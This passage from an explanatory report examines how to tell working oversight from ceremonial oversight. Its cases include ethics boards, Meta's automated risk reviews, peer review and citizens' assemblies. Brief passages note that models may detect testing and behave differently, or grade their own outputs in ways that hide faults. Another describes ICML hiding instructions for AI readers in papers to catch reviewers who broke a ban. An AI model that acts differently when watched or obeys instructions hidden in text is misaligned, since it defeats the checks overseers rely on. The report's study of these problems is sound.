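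The surveillance court does well on the second indicator because its lawyers write their own analysis. It does less well on the third because its facts come mainly from the government, which wants the surveillance.

Refusals that hurt the organisation's business are probably the hardest indicator to fake. An organisation can easily arrange for its board to send back a few papers each year, but it is unlikely to delay a profitable launch by three months just for appearances. A good board may go for years without needing to make such a refusal, though, so the absence of one proves little.

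AI-written board papers deserve particular attention because they can leave out uncertainty. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "uncertainty laundering" for turning weakly supported results into polished documents that no longer mention the uncertainty. Suppose testers try a software update on 200 claims and find six errors, an error rate of 3 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.4 to 6.4 per cent. An AI then summarises the results for the board as "97 per cent accurate". At 1,000 recommendations a day, the update could produce 14 to 64 errors daily, but members who read only the summary would expect 30. The auditor can detect this by choosing a few sentences that the board relied on and tracing each one back to the test results.

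### A planted study at three ethics boards

In the United States, an institutional review board, or research ethics board, must approve trials of experimental drugs and medical devices on people before they begin. Some boards are independent companies that charge for their reviews. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public programmes for Congress, tested three of these companies with an invented study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) presented the results to a congressional hearing.

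*An Overseer of Trials in Medicine Draws Fire* (Meier, 2009) names the product as Adhesiabloc. It was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and the plan was to pour a litre of it into the patient's abdomen. The investigators had invented the product, the company and the researcher, and had forged the researcher's medical licence.

Two boards refused to approve the study. One asked for the results of animal tests mentioned in the papers, and a member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third, Coast IRB of Colorado Springs, asked for simpler language in the consent form and then approved the study unanimously. According to its minutes, members thought the product was "probably very safe". They had accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared it, although a search of the FDA's online database would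 have shown no clearance.

Coast's approval of the fake study is more informative than a refusal rate, because a competent board would clearly have stopped this study.

Coast defended itself in a statement published by Applied Clinical Trials, accusing the investigators of mail and wire fraud and pointing out that they had forged the medical licence when it asked for proof. The forgery is a reasonable excuse for believing that the researcher existed, and none of the three boards questioned the licence. But it does not explain why Coast considered the procedure safe when the other two boards saw the danger in the papers they received.

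One approval out of three is weak evidence of how often ethics boards fail, especially since the investigators had chosen boards with lighter paperwork. But it does show that an auditor can test a board with a planted case, even though the auditor may get only one or two attempts. The case has to be bad enough that any competent board would refuse it.

The investigators also created a fake ethics board with a website, a mailbox and invented officials. Its president was a three-legged dog named Trooper, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the official record of the hearing. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board online without checking it. One real company sent it a study involving surgery, and five others made enquiries. The board looked enough like a real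 one to attract business, though it could not review anything.

### What changed after 2009

Coast stopped taking on new FDA-regulated studies and adding people to existing ones, which affected about 300 studies. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter* (2009) called this a precaution, because the agency had no specific knowledge that any of the studies were unsafe. According to PharmaTimes, Coast's clients lost confidence in it. Koustas reported in *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (2009) that by the end of the month it was closing.

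The wider system changed less. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that officials still inspected few of the country's roughly 2,300 boards. The office responsible for protecting research participants aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, while the FDA averaged 133 a year. Neither had assessed how well the boards protect people. Independent boards' share of reviews of certain drug studies rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021.

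GAO recommended that officials examine ways to measure review boards' effectiveness, and suggested using "mock protocols", fake studies like the one GAO had used itself. Officials consulted experts and held public meetings but adopted no new measure. GAO still marked the recommendation as implemented because the consultation met its intent. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, and is exploring AI tools to help it carry out more inspections.

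Ethics boards could also use AI to screen studies before members read them. A tool that checks databases could have exposed Coast's mistake about the FDA clearance in seconds. But if the tool labels some studies as low-risk and members only glance at those, the board's protection depends on the labels. An auditor testing the board with a fake study would have to submit it before the screening, as with other planted errors.

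### Meta's automated risk reviews

For years, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had staff assess the risks of new features before launch. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (Allyn and Bond, May 2025) reports on internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so. People still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but the product team decides whether to ask for one of these reviews.

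Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents also showed that it was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both can be true, since a small change to a product for teenagers may carry little risk, but much depends on who decides that a change is small. The AI bases its decision on the product team's answers, and Meta judges product teams partly by how quickly they launch.

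In October 2025 Meta also cut jobs in its risk organisation. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, gave no number, while Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put it at more than 100. Meta said technology could now handle routine work. Citing the news site The Information, EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* reported that privacy teams might lose their say in whether to delay launches. If they did, they also lost the power to impose a cost, the sixth indicator in the table.

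Meta moved most decisions to software and told its staff so, instead of having people sign off on every launch without real review. That leaves the audits as the main human check on those decisions. Outsiders don't know how many decisions Meta audits, how many it reverses, or whether an audit has ever stopped a launch.

They also don't know how often the human reviewers used to change a product, so they can't tell how much protection the company has given up. One former employee told Allyn and Bond that public scrutiny after launches regularly revealed problems that Meta should have taken more seriously. This suggests that the human reviewers also missed problems, or that managers ignored what they found.

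Meta could settle much of this by having experienced reviewers assess a random sample of questionnaires without seeing the AI's decisions, and publishing how often the reviewers and the AI disagree. The European Union may offer another comparison because, according to the documents, Meta's Irish headquarters will keep control of decisions about products and data there. If the Irish office required changes to a product that the automated process had approved unchanged elsewhere, someone should find out whether stricter European law or better reviewing explains the difference.

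### Safety committees at AI companies

A safety committee at an AI company may have to judge whether a new model is safe to release. It relies on evaluations, and AI can help write the test questions, grade the answers and draft the report. The committee may then be reading one AI system's account of another, or even a model's account of itself.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) explains why publishing more information may not solve this problem. When a company keeps a sentencing tool's method secret, a court can in principle order the company to disclose it, and a statistician can check it. Disclosure helps less when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, as recent models can. It also helps less when the AI is part of the process that governs it, because the AI may have shaped what the company discloses.

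Access to raw evidence is less useful to a committee when the model being tested helped produce that evidence. Suppose a model grades its own test answers and overlooks a certain kind of dangerous advice. The scores, the summary and the final report will all agree, and a member who traces the report back to the scores will find nothing wrong. To find the error, she would have to read the answers, or have people or an unrelated AI system grade a sample. The committee could also mix in some answers with known faults before grading starts, and check whether the report mentions them.

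Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, from those for sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies, and offers the resulting pattern as a hypothesis. One person rated all six. The companies' commitments were the weakest in design and also among those that covered the most capable AI, so the comparison can't show whether oversight suffers because the AI is so capable or because the companies wrote weak rules for themselves, which would be much easier to fix.

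What outsiders can learn about a board depends heavily on who can force it to release its papers.

| Body | What outsiders can document | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court | How many drafts it changed or refused | The drafts, and how much the changes mattered |
| Coast IRB | Its minutes, votes and emails about the fake study | How carefully it reviewed other studies |
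| Meta's risk reviews | The planned process, the job cuts and Meta's explanation | Audit results, and launches that a review changed or stopped |
| AI company safety committees | The company's public commitments and published reports | Early drafts, dissent, delayed releases, and how much of the papers AI wrote |

Missing information is not evidence that a committee is ceremonial. A company that wants credit for its committee could let an outside auditor read the committee's papers in confidence and publish the conclusions.

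### Reconstructing one decision backwards

An auditor with access to the papers can take one decision and work backwards from the outcome. At each document, she asks whether anyone who came later could realistically have changed the result, and whether they tried. She is looking for the document that settled the decision, which is the earliest one after which nobody seriously reconsidered it.

Coast's approval can serve as an example because Congress obtained its records. This account comes mostly from the hearing's chairman, Bart Stupak, who was highly critical of Coast.

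1. The board voted 7–0 to approve the study.
2. The chair had not read the full protocol. She relied on the recommendation of a doctor who had reviewed it.
3. The doctor relied on the sponsor's description. Nobody at Coast looked at the data that the description cited.
4. The doctor had asked whether the FDA really had cleared the product, but nobody contacted the FDA. He told the board that the answer would not change his recommendation.
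5. The claims about safety and FDA clearance came from papers that the investigators had made up.

The doctor's recommendation probably mattered more to the approval than the false FDA claim did. At least one member relied on his recommendation and voted without reading the full protocol. The minutes show that the board used the FDA claim to skip a risk assessment, but the doctor said he would have recommended approval without it. A new rule requiring staff to check the FDA's database would have caught this fake study, but not a dangerous real one with honest paperwork. A second member who had to read everything and write a separate opinion might have caught both.

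Coast found the problem once it had a reason to look. Its chief executive told the committee's staff that Coast needed only seconds to see that the device was not real, and four to five hours to establish that the whole study was a sham. Coast made these checks five months after approving the study, and only after Congress had asked for documents. It usually voted within 48 hours of receiving a study.

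The same method may show that an AI had little to do with a decision. Suppose the benefits agency's board approved a plan in June to extend the AI to carers' benefits. An AI had drafted the paper for the meeting, which offered the board a choice between extending it now and extending it in three months. The auditor finds that the AI left out the option to refuse because the project team had told it to include only those two. The team did this because in February the director had signed a contract that charged the agency for the extension whatever the board decided. The contract had fixed the decision four months before the board met, so the remedy is to show the board such contracts before anyone signs them.

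In hindsight, any chain of documents can seem to lead inevitably to its outcome, so the auditor should also reconstruct the proposal that the board cut in half and find out what the members had seen that time, and when. If they had seen the raw test results, or had received the paper before the director committed any money, she has a better idea of what the board needs in order to do its job.

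## Examining legislatures, citizens' assemblies and peer review

Suppose the benefits agency wants to let caseworkers hold doubtful new claims for ten working days instead of five. It asks the public for comments and receives 2,000. It also sets up a citizens' assembly, in which 40 residents picked by lot study the question, discuss it and make recommendations.

Legislatures, citizens' assemblies and peer reviewers deliberate, meaning that they exchange reasons before they decide. They do their job if one member's argument can change the outcome and if the members answer for that outcome to the people they represent. Legislators answer to voters at elections. Members of a citizens' assembly are not elected, so they answer to the public mainly by addressing its comments and explaining their recommendations. In peer review, where researchers judge each other's papers before publication, it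 matters most that a reviewer's argument can change the decision.

### Where AI can take over the substance

At the agency's assembly, AI might first suggest the questions. If it suggests five about how long a hold should last and none about whether to hold payments at all, members will probably debate only the length. It then condenses the 2,000 comments into six pages. Thirty of the comments come from people in hostels who would lose their rooms if their first payment came late. If the summary leaves this out, the assembly will hear about it only if a member happens to know. AI then drafts the recommendations. Members may also ask a chatbot to help with their speeches, so two people on opposite sides could read out arguments from the same system.

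*Agora* (2026), a paper on teaching people to find consensus, cites a count of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, from setting the agenda to writing consensus statements. The assembly still debates and votes while AI is used in these ways.

Governments already use AI at some of these stages. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters, and the councillor who had proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. The vote may still have been meaningful, because the councillor had chosen the policy and the other members could read what they were passing. In 2025 the Scottish government tested Consult, a tool that sorts consultation replies into themes, on more than 2,000 replies about cosmetic procedures. The British government, which built the tool, reported that its results nearly matched those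 officials had reached by hand. Agreement on the common themes is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that the tool would pick up an argument that only 30 people made.

### How to recognise a rubber-stamp parliament

Political scientists had a similar problem long before AI. In Britain the government usually controls a majority in the House of Commons, and Russell notes in *The Policy Power of the Westminster Parliament* (2015) that people have complained of Parliament's powerlessness for more than a century. Government defeats, delayed or withdrawn bills, and adopted amendments don't necessarily disprove this, because a government can reverse a defeat at a later stage or withdraw a bill for its own reasons, and ministers themselves propose most of the amendments that pass.

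*Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, by Russell, Gover and colleagues, examines all 4,361 amendments proposed to 12 government bills from 2005 to 2012. Ministers proposed 886, and 95 per cent passed. Other members proposed 3,475, of which 125 passed, but Parliament later overturned 99, leaving only 26, or 0.75 per cent. This makes Parliament look like a rubber stamp.

That count misses a common sequence of events. A member proposes a change, the minister promises to think about it, the member withdraws the amendment, and some weeks later the minister proposes something similar. To capture this, Russell and colleagues grouped amendments into "strands". An auditor can use the same method on any body that keeps its drafts:

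1. Collect every proposed change from every stage, including those that members withdrew or lost.
2. Link the proposals that would have had a similar effect into one strand, whoever made them.
3. Record who made the first proposal in each strand.
4. Check whether the final text contains the change, in anyone's wording.
5. Interview the people involved about why the change happened.

The 4,361 amendments formed 2,050 strands, of which 476 contributed to a change in policy. Members other than ministers started 294 of those 476, or 62 per cent. About 16 per cent of all the strands they started had some success. Most ministerial amendments had little policy substance, and 60 per cent of those with substance followed pressure from other members.

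Many of the failed amendments were not real defeats either. Opposition members told the researchers that they often proposed amendments only to make a minister explain the bill, and some of these would have made the bill incoherent if they had passed.

The method depends on someone's judgement of which proposals are similar. A minister may also have planned a change before a member asked for it, which is why Russell and colleagues conducted more than 120 interviews. Twelve bills can't represent all legislation, and events on one bill inflated the success rate for 2010 to 2012. Still, the evidence makes it hard to argue that Parliament had almost no effect on these bills.

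### Tracing the assembly's recommendations

Suppose that members of the agency's assembly propose 30 amendments to the AI's draft and adopt two as written, and that the AI revises the draft after each discussion. The auditor groups the amendments into 18 strands and finds nine of those strands in the final text, seven of them in the AI's wording. Counting only the two adopted amendments would greatly understate the members' influence.

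When an assembly uses AI, the auditor should also trace the final text back to its origins. Suppose the assembly makes 20 recommendations, of which nine began with members, four with comments from the public, and seven with the AI's first draft. People originated 13 of the 20, or 65 per cent.

The other seven may still be legitimate, since members may have examined them and agreed. The auditor should look up how long the assembly discussed each one. If it passed five of them without discussion, the AI in effect made those five recommendations. She should also ask members where their own proposals came from, because some may have come from a chatbot.

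### Promises that nobody keeps

The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg compared the rights that countries' constitutions promise with the rights that their governments respect, in three groups: personal integrity rights, civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. According to their summary in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of sham constitutions*, the countries with the worst scores promise a wide range of rights and fail to uphold them. Sudan came last, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda was not among the worst 25, although its record was "undeniably bad".

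A country whose constitution promises little can't score very badly as a sham, however it behaves. China's constitution was among the 25 worst shams in 1986. By 2006, according to I-CONnect's *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China*, it had moved to the list of the 25 weakest constitutions, which neither promise nor deliver much.

An assembly could improve its score in the same way. Suppose its charter makes eight promises, including that members set the agenda, that a person reads every comment and that the director answers each recommendation in writing. The auditor finds the agency kept three. If the agency deletes the other five promises next year, the gap disappears but the assembly is no stronger. The auditor should therefore report both how many promises the charter makes and how many the agency keeps.

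### Did the debate change anything?

Members can vote in secret before and after a debate to show whether it changed their minds. The totals alone can understate how many did. If 26 of the 40 members favour the longer hold before the debate and 24 afterwards, twelve could have changed their minds, with seven turning against it and five in favour.

An AI summary complicates this, because it may change members' minds before they speak to each other. The agency should therefore ballot members three times: before they read anything, after they read the summary, and after the debate. If 11 of the 12 switches come between the first and second ballots, the summary persuaded members far more than their own arguments did.

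To find out whether minority arguments reach the summary, the auditor can read a random sample of the comments herself. A sample of 200 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of the 30 comments from people in hostels. She lists every distinct argument in her sample and checks which appear in the six-page summary. A good summary may leave some out, but someone should be able to explain why each was omitted.

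She can also have a second team summarise the same comments independently. If one summary contains 12 arguments and the other 10, with 8 in common, there are 14 distinct arguments and the overlap is 8 ÷ 14, or 57 per cent. A low figure means that what members hear depends heavily on who, or what, wrote the summary. A high figure is less informative if both teams used similar AI systems, which may miss the same arguments.

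Finally, the auditor can interview members a week after the vote, without letting them consult their papers, and ask what they voted for, who would lose by it and what the best argument against it was. Some people vote sensibly but explain themselves badly, so she should be slow to judge any one member. But if hardly anyone can say what a recommendation does, the assembly approved it without deliberating.

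### How many peer reviews does AI write?

Peer review offers the best figures on AI in deliberation, because some conferences publish their reviews. In November 2025 the detection company Pangram analysed the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that AI had fully written 15,899 of them and that more than half showed some use of AI.

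Pangram sells the detector, but an outside test largely supports its accuracy. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested it on reviews from before 2018 and on AI-written reviews of the same papers. It flagged none of the human reviews, although some of them may have been in its training data. Pangram and a rival detector each caught more than 95 per cent of the fully AI-written reviews. But when AI had only polished a human review, Pangram still labelled it fully AI-written 3.1 per cent of the time.

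This error alone can't explain the 21 per cent. Even if half of all ICLR reviews had been written by people and polished by AI, the error would have added less than 2 percentage points. Reviews that AI expanded from a person's notes are a bigger uncertainty, because the reviewer may have supplied the judgement even though the AI wrote the sentences. Saha and colleagues suspect that the 21 per cent includes such reviews.

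ICLR (2026) responded by running two detectors on every review and telling area chairs, the researchers who supervise reviewers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The area chairs treated a flag as one sign of low quality among others. ICLR did not want to punish reviewers whose judgements were sound and who had used AI to help with the writing.

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand papers and polish their text. The organisers hid instructions in each paper telling any AI that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this caught 795 reviews by people who had agreed to the ban. ICML removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by the offenders or their co-authors.

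Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, add two other estimates for reviewers under the ban.

| Method | Result under the ban | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% of reviews | Reviewers who gave the paper to an AI and copied its output |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers | Any use that reviewers admitted |
| Pangram, on a sample | 48% of reviews | Text that looks wholly or partly AI-written |

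The hidden phrases produce almost no false accusations but miss most violations. The survey probably also understates the share of reviewers who broke the rule, because it excluded the people ICML had caught and relied on volunteers. Pangram's figure may include some permitted use, since the ban allowed grammar checkers. The true share is uncertain, but all three methods show that some reviewers broke a rule they had accepted.

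### A trial of the ban

As an experiment, ICML also randomly selected 10 per cent of the papers whose authors allowed AI and moved them to reviewers under the ban. Pangram classed 59 per cent of the reviews of these papers as human-written, compared with 37 per cent for the rest, so the ban changed behaviour. The ban hardly changed the results, though. ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of papers under the ban and 26.5 per cent of the others, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 6.

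This casts doubt on one of Emi's conclusions. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores at ICLR, and Emi inferred that reviewers were relying on overly positive AI assessments instead of their own judgement. But if AI raised scores a great deal, the papers whose reviewers could use it should have scored noticeably higher at ICML. The ICLR scores may instead have been higher because reviewers who use AI are more lenient.

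The trial doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Allowing for chance, scores could have been up to about 0.05 points higher without the ban. The ban changed how people wrote only about 22 reviews in 100, so the effect on each of those could be as large as

0.05 ÷ 0.22 = 0.23 points

The acceptance rate and average score can also stay the same when AI changes which papers are accepted. For example, AI could lead reviewers to reject 100 original papers and accept 100 conventional ones instead. Testing this would require comparing decisions made with and without AI on the same papers, with enough reviewers per paper to separate AI's influence from ordinary disagreement.

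Asking reviewers whether they stand behind their reviews gives more direct evidence. Among those who had used AI, 83 per cent told Kim and colleagues that they stood behind every substantive claim they had made, but about one in six did not. Some area chairs also used AI to combine the reviews, so an AI may sometimes be summarising what another AI wrote.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR adopted something close to the blind-first method. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires anyone who uses AI on a review to also submit their original, self-written assessment and their exchanges with the AI. This lets the organisers see what the AI contributed. But the policy treats a "substantial mismatch" between the two versions as misrepresentation, which could discourage a reviewer from changing her mind when the AI points out a real error.

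### AI as a mediator

The Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind, helps small groups find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Each person writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model drafts several possible group statements (32, for example). A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in an election. People then rank the leading statements themselves and criticise the winner, the AI revises it, and they vote again.

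Participants endorsed these statements more than statements written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted minority views in proportion to how many people held them, and the revised statements gave those views somewhat more weight. The system's own developers ran the experiment, though they repeated it with a representative British sample.

Endorsement has the same weakness as other approval rates. People may endorse a statement because it captures what they think or because it is too vague to reject. The critiques are better evidence of influence, because an auditor can check whether a particular objection changed the next version. If an organiser skipped the critiques and the real votes to save time, the group would receive a result that none of its members had voted on.

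*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways AI could help people who disagree with a powerful majority. In an experiment with 96 participants, discussions became more balanced and people more satisfied when the AI produced counterarguments. When the AI instead passed on messages from minority members, they took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Getting an argument into the discussion is therefore not enough if the group dismisses it.

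*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and lets people delegate deliberation to AI representatives. It argues that AI mediators save time for organisers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Delegation would remove that work, but participants would also lose the chance to hear an unfamiliar reason and change their minds, unless their representatives reported the reason back to them.

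### Help or substitution?

There is a good case for using AI in all these bodies. Few people can give up four weekends for an assembly, and those who can are often better off or better organised. AI can read every comment, translate it and help an inarticulate person make a strong argument. Peer review without AI was never a very reliable standard. In one experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews identified an error that researchers had inserted in a paper.

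*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for replacing human reviewers with AI. The study compared AI reviews of 124 social-science and other scholarly papers with reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge from a different company preferred the AI reviews on every criterion, and former journal editors who judged a sample agreed. The AI also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The study did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, or what would happen to a field if most of its reviews came from a few AI systems.

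If a journal wants only to find errors, these results are a reason to let AI do much of the work openly. Peer review is ceremonial when a journal promises authors the judgement of their peers but a reviewer signs off on what an AI decided.

Members of parliament have relied on staff for drafts and speeches for generations, and few people think a minister loses power to a civil servant by reading out text the civil servant wrote. But staff work for a particular member, who can tell them what she wants and dismiss them if they ignore it. Rival parties also employ different staff, so each side can attack what the other leaves out. If members on all sides use the same AI system, they may all miss the same argument.

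Some conferences have added AI to peer review without removing anyone's judgement. In 2026, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave papers a labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. ICLR 2027 offered authors AI feedback before they submitted, and Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) promised in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that reviewers would never see it. When ICML's authors used an earlier version of the tool, 31 per cent of respondents with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments. In each case, people can ignore the AI's contribution, and an outsider can tell it apart from theirs.

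The benefits agency can test its own assembly more directly by rerunning the drafting AI without the record of the debate. Because AI output varies, the agency should do perhaps ten runs without the record and ten with it. If both sets contain nearly the same 20 recommendations, what the members said made little difference to the text. They may still have considered the draft carefully and agreed with it, in which case they should be able to explain why. But if the recommendation on ten-day holds exempts people in hostels only when the AI has the record, a member's argument changed the outcome.

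## Reaching a verdict and repairing the oversight

The auditor now has to use the log, the planted errors and the blind-first test to reach a verdict on the benefits agency's reviewers, and the director has to decide what to change.

### Adding up the agency's results

At a catch rate of 15 per cent, reviewers stop about 4.5 of the AI's 30 daily errors. The other 15.5 of their 20 overrides must therefore reverse correct recommendations. They leave 25.5 errors uncorrected and add 15.5 of their own:

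This calculation assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones. The measured rate of 15 per cent could also differ from the true rate by chance, so the auditor repeats the calculation for both ends of the 95 per cent interval.

| True catch rate | Errors stopped | Correct recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.4 | 17.6 | 45 |
| 15% | 4.5 | 15.5 | 41 |
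| 26% | 7.8 | 12.2 | 34 |
| 33% | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Review does harm across the whole interval. To break even, reviewers would have to catch 33 per cent of errors, so real errors would have to be more than twice as easy to catch as the planted ones. The airport evidence suggests the opposite, since screeners there caught a smaller share of real items than of planted images.

The senior caseworkers' recheck of 100 overrides supports the same conclusion without relying on planted errors. Review reduces errors only if more than half of all overrides are right, but just 22 of these 100 corrected a real mistake, with a 95 per cent interval of 15 to 31 per cent. That range implies between 38 and 44 wrong decisions a day.

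The agency might still defend the reviewers if the errors they stop are much more serious than those they introduce. At the measured rate, they stop 4.5 errors for every 15.5 they introduce, so each stopped error would need to be about 3.4 times as serious as each new one. Across the interval, that figure ranges from 1.6 to 7.3. The auditor can check this by reading the rechecked overrides and noting how each one affected the claimant.

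The agency also promised that an official could explain each decision, and none of these tests covers that. To test it, she could pick 50 recent decisions and ask the caseworkers who signed them to explain each one from the documents, without the AI's summary.

### Working, weak or ceremonial

The table below sorts oversight into three grades. The boundaries are based on judgement and have not been validated, so another auditor could reasonably set the lowest boundary at 10 or 30 per cent.

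| Evidence | Working | Weak | Ceremonial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate for planted errors | Meets the stated target (67% here) | From 20% up to the target | Below 20% |
| Wrong decisions, compared with the AI alone | Clearly fewer | Slightly fewer, or too close to tell | As many or more |
| Sound objections kept after seeing the AI's output | Most | Some | Hardly any |
| Response when the same fault recurs | On time | Late | None |

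The reviewers fall in the last column on the first three rows. They caught 15 per cent, added errors overall, and kept at most two of their 12 sound objections. If the true catch rate were 26 per cent, the first row would move to "weak" but the other two would not. Suppose the director also took five weeks to correct a recurring fault, instead of the promised two working days. The correction was late, but it shows that some overrides eventually reach the software.

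It is fair to call the review ceremonial as a way of catching errors, but it still affects claimants by reversing 15 correct recommendations a day.

The agency's other bodies need their own verdicts, because a single grade for the whole agency would hide the differences between them. The review board refused nothing last year, but it halved the number of claims that the AI could pay without review, so it is weak rather than ceremonial. The citizens' assembly did better, since people came up with 13 of its 20 recommendations. A capability trap is a lasting state, so the auditor cannot show that the agency is in one without at least one more round of tests after the agency has tried to improve.

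### When indicators become targets

If the director starts rewarding good results on these tests, staff will have a reason to produce the results without the oversight. International lending offers evidence of this. *Aiming at the Wrong Targets* (Buntaine, Parks and Buch, 2017) examined World Bank lending for managing the environment and natural resources, much of which aims to improve public institutions. When funding depended on meeting performance targets, borrowing countries tended to choose easy ones, which measured how an institution was organised instead of whether it solved public problems. Such targets let governments "declare victory", as one of the researchers put it in Brookings' *Why developing countries get stuck with weak institutions*.

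The study covers one kind of lending, and its borrowers had a say in their own targets. The benefits agency's reviewers have no say in theirs, although they can choose how to meet them. An AI company that picks the measure the public will use to judge its safety committee is in much the same position as the borrowers.

An override quota would be especially harmful. Suppose the director wants the approval rate down to 96 per cent, so reviewers add 20 overrides a day, chosen more or less at random. These would prevent about half an error a day and reverse more than 19 correct recommendations. Wrong decisions would rise from 41 to about 60 a day, while the approval rate would still be consistent with the agency's promises.

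A minimum review time is easy to fake, and it hinders careful reviewers. Spending at least four minutes on each of 100 claims takes up 400 of a reviewer's 420 minutes, so someone who used to hurry through simple claims and spend half an hour on a suspicious one could no longer do so. If the agency demands written reasons that cite a page number, reviewers can ask an AI to supply both.

Several safeguards make this harder. Someone outside the agency can choose the planted errors and keep them secret. The agency can publish the catch rate only with the false alarm rate, so that nobody gains by rejecting everything. It can also change some measures without notice, for example by checking reasons against documents in one quarter and comparing refusals with awards in the next. At least one measure should stay the same so that the agency can follow a trend, and that measure should not affect anyone's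 pay.

An outside testing firm that hopes for another contract may go easy on the director who hired it, so a body that answers to parliament or the courts would be a better choice.

### Could more regulation mean less control?

When oversight is judged ceremonial, a common response is to add another layer. Frimpong (2026) argues in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* that, as AI becomes more complex, regulatory pressure can lead an organisation to add structures that themselves weaken its control. This claim goes further than Meyer and Rowan's description of formal structure diverging from daily work.

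The paper describes four ways this could happen. Duties spread across legal, compliance, ethics and technology departments until nobody clearly has the power to decide. Organisations set up visible committees that cannot veto anything. They come to depend on outside suppliers for AI and compliance tools but remain accountable for systems they can't inspect. Layers of approval and fear of liability slow the response to faults.

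At the benefits agency, the director has promised to correct or suspend the software within two working days once a fault recurs. Suppose new rules lead her to require approval from the legal, data protection and ethics teams in turn, and each takes three working days. Each approval might be easy to justify separately, but together they would let a fault that causes five wrong decisions a day run for nine more working days and produce 45 more wrong decisions.

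Frimpong's paper is theoretical and calls for empirical tests. Some of its support comes from an earlier study by Frimpong and Botchey, which found that many AI governance roles are advisory and short of resources. That finding shows that the roles are weak, but not that regulation weakened them. A simple correlation would not show this either, because regulators concentrate on complex, high-stakes AI, which is harder to control with or without rules. Organisations also buy AI from suppliers for cost reasons unrelated to regulation.

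The cases in earlier sections give mixed support to the hypothesis. Some managers at Polish job centres discouraged overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, which fits it. In the Uber case, however, the law let drivers challenge human review that was little more than symbolic. Rules that reward paperwork may well reduce control, but it may increase if the rules require someone to check what the reviewer did.

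The EU has postponed its duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027, so there is still time to test this hypothesis. Agencies could measure their catch rates, and how long they take to suspend an AI system, before and after that date. Similar agencies outside the EU could serve as a comparison. If control fell only where the new duties applied, that would support the hypothesis.

Frimpong recommends that organisations give someone a clear veto and the power to pause a system, and that they secure technical access and audit rights from suppliers. Frimpong does not oppose regulation, and recommends that regulators check for these abilities. The advice is sensible even if the hypothesis is wrong.

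### Starting from the problem

Andrews and colleagues, the state-building researchers, developed their remedy by asking why copied reforms so often fail. The remedy, called problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA), has four principles: starting from a problem that local people recognise, giving them room to experiment, learning from each attempt while it is still under way, and involving everyone whose cooperation the change needs.

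They suggest finding the problem by repeatedly asking why something matters. In their example, an official complains that her country scores a D for procurement because it has no law requiring competitive bidding. Several questions later, she gets to the real problem, which is that government pays too much for poor goods and public services suffer. Textbooks in the example cost 30 per cent more than in neighbouring countries and arrive a month late. A new law might not fix the price or the delay, and the government might do better to keep its single supplier, sign the contract earlier and ask communities to inspect deliveries, though that could leave its score unchanged.

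The agency's director might likewise begin by saying that reviewers approve too much. If she keeps asking why that matters, she may reach a more useful statement, such as that the AI overlooks changes in who lives with a claimant, so people fall behind on their rent. The best repair may then have little to do with reviewers. The agency could have the software display every letter about a change of household, or correct the fault in the AI.

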